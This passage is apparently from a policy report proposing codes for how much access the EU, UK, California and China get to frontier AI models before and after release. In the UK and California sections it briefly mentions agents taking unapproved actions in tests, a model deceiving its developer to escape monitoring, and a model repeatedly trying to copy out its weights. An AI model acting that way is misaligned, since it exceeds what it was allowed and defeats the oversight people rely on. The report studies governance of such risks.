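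There is no public record of an evaluation under Article 92. However, a different EU body, the cybersecurity agency ENISA, began testing one of the most capable American models, Anthropic's Mythos 5, in September 2026, according to The New Indian Express' *EU's cybersecurity agency tests Mythos AI model after Anthropic grants access* (2026). BDM's *Après cinq mois de négociations, l’UE accède enfin à Claude Mythos 5* (2026) adds that the talks over access took five months and that ENISA was also testing OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

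ENISA needs its own record, with an authority code of 1 or 2, because Anthropic agreed to the access. Entering it under the AI Office would suggest that the access resulted from Article 92. The purpose of the tests is "unclear" because "testing" could mean either judging how dangerous the model is or using it to find vulnerabilities in European networks.

Hungary has proposed placing EU safety teams inside frontier developers, according to Martino Lena's *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices* (2026). If those teams could observe models in use, the code for internal deployment would rise to 3. Martino Lena argues that access alone will still leave officials without important evidence about how developers choose to define "safe" and when they choose to stop testing. She proposes a public taxonomy of such choices. The AI Office could already ask about them under Article 91, though a company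 that never recorded them as choices would have little to hand over.

### British access by consent

The UK AI Security Institute has no comparable powers, but OpenAI has described giving it a good deal. Between May and August 2025 the institute tested safeguards against biological misuse in GPT-5 and ChatGPT Agent. CyberScoop reported that OpenAI supplied these things for the work:

- prototypes of safeguards that were not public
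- test models without any guardrails
- internal guidance on safety policy
- access to the models that monitor safety inside the company

This supports at least a 1 each for queries, safeguards off and helpful-only models, which gives the table's minimum of 3. The true total is probably higher. The code for helpful-only models is not automatically 2, because "without guardrails" has sometimes described models that still refuse some requests. The internal guidance also supports at least a 1 for information about mitigations.

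OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025. If the institute had GPT-5 itself in May, it had access more than 40 business days before release, and the timing code would be at least 2, or 3 if OpenAI's own staff were not yet using the model. But the work may have begun with earlier models or with the safeguards alone, so the code is 1 to 3. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in late September, scores 1.

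The institute has also been running its own demanding tests. Schwab and colleagues note that in July 2026 it reported 19 occasions, across ten evaluation runs, when AI agents took unapproved actions.

British and American testers were working together in 2025. On 25 September, NIST (2025) credited research by its own centre and the UK AI Security Institute with improving the security of OpenAI's and Anthropic's models. On 24 September 2026, Politico's Sophia Cai and Joseph Bambridge reported that the White House, through the Office of the National Cyber Director, had asked both companies to keep new models from the institute until US agencies had tested them (summarised in Stan, 2026, *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*). A British official confirmed the story to Bloomberg the next day.

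A senior American official told Politico that this "has been our policy with every new frontier model". If so, the policy must have allowed British testing before September, since the institute helped attack Fable 5's safeguards before that model launched in June. The policy may have required only that the Americans go first. Going second is a small disadvantage if the gap before launch is long enough, but if it is short, the British may get no access before release.

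That seems to have happened in September. Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 only to a set of American organisations and did not give it to the institute. On 22 September, Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) reports that the request covered these too. Once those three models were on sale, the institute could presumably query them like any customer, so it lost early access and anything deeper than queries. The timing code for these models is 0, with a flag because the evidence is press reporting.

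The Telegraph reported on 11 October that Washington had reversed its decision. Neither the request nor the reversal has a public date, so the coder enters "by 24 September" for the start and "by 11 October" for the end. The often-quoted 17 days is the time between the two newspaper reports, and the interruption itself could have been longer or shorter.

*UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* (Butcher, 2026) credits the reversal to lobbying by the British AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, and says it restored access to unreleased models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (The Straits Times, 2026) more cautiously describes the reversal as permission for American developers to share models early. Permission doesn't oblige a company to share anything, so the institute has the same rights in December as it had in August.

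### The missing British statute

A statute could change that, but none is close. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman, 2025) reports that the government elected in 2024 promised to regulate the most advanced AI but had not done so a year later. The paper proposes a flexible regulator for frontier development. In September 2026 a parliamentary committee called for an AI bill, but Prime Minister Andy Burnham indicated that international principles should come first (*Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation*, Business Quarter, December 2026).

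The nearest thing to legislation is the set of amendments to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill that Narayan was due to announce in October. According to Butcher, they would tighten the rules on reporting AI-related security breaches for companies that run critical infrastructure. A water company would have to report that an AI agent had broken into its systems, but the agent's developer would not have to show the institute anything. Passing the amendments would therefore not change any of the codes.

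### What California's developers have to send

California's Senate Bill 53, in force since 1 January 2026, applies to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Two of its provisions require developers to send information directly to the state's Office of Emergency Services.

One duty requires a developer with annual revenue above $500 million to send the office a summary of any assessment it has made of catastrophic risk from using its own models internally. The summary is due every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that the developer chooses and reports to the office. The other duty is to report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury. A model that deceives its developer to escape monitoring can count as such an incident if it does so outside a test and in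 a way that makes a catastrophe materially more likely.

These duties are unusual because the first applies to models the public may never see. But they entitle the state only to information. The law doesn't let officials query a model, send in testers or obtain weights. The text is public and complete, so the code for model access is a firm 0. Officials also can't order a new assessment, so they have to rely on those the developer has made.

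The code for internal deployment is 1 or 2 because the law doesn't specify what the summaries contain. A 2 requires some information on capabilities, usage, mitigations and governance. A developer could cover all four subjects or send two paragraphs concluding that the risk is low. The summaries might also include test results or details of mitigations. Each of three more kinds of information could therefore add at most 2, which gives the total of 1 to 8.

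A developer that fails to send a required document faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation. Some coders might prefer a 3 because the state's attorney general has to sue for the penalty. The scheme gives a 4 because the penalty is for the failure itself, whereas with an FTC demand it is for defying a court. The maximum is much smaller than the European one, but the authority code doesn't measure the size of a penalty.

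The practice codes are U and may stay that way. The law exempts these reports from public-records requests. From 2027 the office must publish an anonymised, combined account of incidents each year, but it doesn't have to do the same for the summaries on internal use.

Schwab and colleagues cite a comparison of the Californian and European incident rules that found no duty to report near misses and no way to combine related incidents that are each too small to report. If a model tried to copy its weights out of the company five times and a monitor stopped it each time, the state might never find out.

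### China's filings and inspections

The main Chinese rules are the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, which seven agencies issued in 2023. They apply to services offered to the public in mainland China. A provider whose service could influence public opinion or mobilise people must carry out a safety assessment and file its algorithm with the authorities. During an inspection, it must give officials "necessary" technical and data support and explain the sources, scale and types of its training data, how people labelled the data and how the algorithm works.

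These duties support a score of at least 1 for training data, for test results with safeguards and for mitigations. They carry penalties, including suspension of a service if a provider refuses to correct a violation, so the authority code for information is 4. Internal deployment scores 0 because the rules exclude organisations that develop and use generative AI without offering it to the public.

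The Measures don't define "technical support", which could cover a test account or, in principle, a copy of the weights. It is therefore unclear whether officials have a right to the model itself, so model access and its authority are both coded U.

People often describe China as requiring approval before release, and in practice its regulators do seem to treat filing a generative AI service as a condition of launch. However, the written rules refer to older provisions on recommendation algorithms, which allow a provider to file up to ten working days after its service begins. The safety assessment comes under separate provisions and is due earlier. A coder would enter 0 for timing based on the older provisions alone, but at least 1 based on how regulators behave. That behaviour belongs in the practice column. No Chinese source gives the number of days before launch when officials first get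 to use a model.

The tests also have a different purpose. A 2024 technical standard called for providers to build a bank of at least 2,000 test questions, draw at least 1,000 at random and get acceptable answers to 90 percent of those. The risks it lists mostly concern content, such as subversion, discrimination and false information. Officials would learn little from a passing result about whether a model could help someone make a pathogen.

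As for practice, the Financial Times reported in July 2024 that officials were putting batches of questions to models from ByteDance, Alibaba and other companies. That supports a score of 1 or 2 for queries in 2024, with a flag, but 2024 is not one of the two years the table covers. The Cyberspace Administration's 1,245 filings show that the procedure is heavily used, but not that every filing included everything the rules allow officials to demand.

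Gaps in the scholarship add to the uncertainty. Rost, for instance, left China out of his comparison because he could not read the Chinese texts. China's U entries are not evidence that Chinese officials see less than British ones.

### Law puts the EU first, and practice the UK

Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which share an underlying model, make it possible to compare the EU and the UK directly.

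| Measure | EU | UK | Leader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authority to obtain a model, December 2026 | 4 | 1–2 | EU |
| Timing in practice, Anthropic's June 2026 models | 0 | at least 1 | UK |

The British institute was trying to break Fable 5's safeguards before the launch on 9 June. ENISA got Mythos 5 in September, which Euronews' *The EU got access to Anthropic's most powerful model, months later* (2026) treats as the EU's first access to the model. An index that scored laws would put the EU well ahead, while one that scored practice based on this model would put the UK ahead.

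The comparison is a little unfair to the EU, whose powers didn't yet apply in June. But the Commission had held them for more than five weeks when ENISA's access became public, and ENISA still got that access through negotiation. The comparison also covers only one release. The British timing code for Mythos 5.1 in September was also 0, so the June result alone was a poor basis for choosing between the British and European approaches.

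The wider practice totals don't show whether the UK or the AI Office ranks higher. The UK has at least 3 points for model access, while the AI Office's total could be anything from 0 to 18. If the AI Office has examined a model without disclosing it, the order could change.

### Powers over companies based elsewhere

None of the six frontier developers used for the American codes is headquartered in the EU. However, the European Commission explains that the AI Act applies to any provider that places a model on the EU market, wherever the provider is based. The EU's right of access therefore covers Anthropic and OpenAI, but this does not guarantee that the EU can enforce it.

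EU officials can't copy the weights from a data centre in Texas themselves, so they need the company to open an interface or send a file. They can press it to do so with fines and exclusion from the EU market. Suppose a developer earns €20 billion a year, €4 billion of it in the EU. It would probably rather pay a €600 million fine than leave, and rather grant access than pay the fine. The EU's right to access is strong against that developer, but close to unenforceable against one that sells nothing in the EU. The riskiest models may also be the ones a company doesn't sell there. Mythos 5.1 went only to American organisations at first.

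A developer's own government can also forbid it to cooperate. In June 2026 the US government used export law to bar every foreign national from two Anthropic models. If the AI Office had demanded access to either model that week, Anthropic would have had to break European or American law. *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (ChinaTechNews, 2026) carries a July CNBC report that the administration was deciding which companies and organisations could have the latest models. A White House official denied that the administration approves releases. In September a request alone was apparently enough to keep a model from the British.

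Schwab and colleagues also discuss more sceptical views. Anton Leicht considers European enforcement against frontier developers politically fragile and thinks countries without such developers should concentrate on how people use AI within their borders. Other researchers point out that AI companies can comply with little effort by giving European customers fuller documents while keeping the model the same everywhere.

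But it helps the examiners if the model is the same everywhere, because from one thorough evaluation in Brussels they also learn something about the model used in the United States and Brazil. A developer could avoid this only by making a separate European version, which is expensive, or by releasing late or not at all in Europe. Leicht's political objection is harder to answer, and the AI Office's requests to OpenAI and Anthropic are the first real test of that objection.

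The UK and China have different problems of reach. Ritchie and colleagues observe that the UK lacks both the EU's market power and America's direct influence over the industry. But Google DeepMind is in London, so a British statute could reach at least one frontier developer's staff and offices, even if an American parent company controlled the weights. China can inspect DeepSeek, Alibaba and Z.ai because they are within its territory. If a foreign service breaks China's rules, the Interim Measures provide for technical blocking, which keeps the model away from Chinese users but doesn't let officials examine it.

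California has the narrowest rights in the table but is best placed to enforce them, because Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta are all headquartered there and a state court can order their executives to appear.

The scheme should therefore include a field for reach, which is a new proposal. The entry is "inside" if the developer has its headquarters or main research staff in the recipient's territory, "market" if it only sells there, and "none" if it does neither. The AI Office's record for Anthropic would combine an authority code of 4 with "market", and California's would combine a 4 with "inside". If Anthropic withdrew from Europe, the AI Office's reach entry would change to "none", but the text of the AI Act and the authority code would not change.
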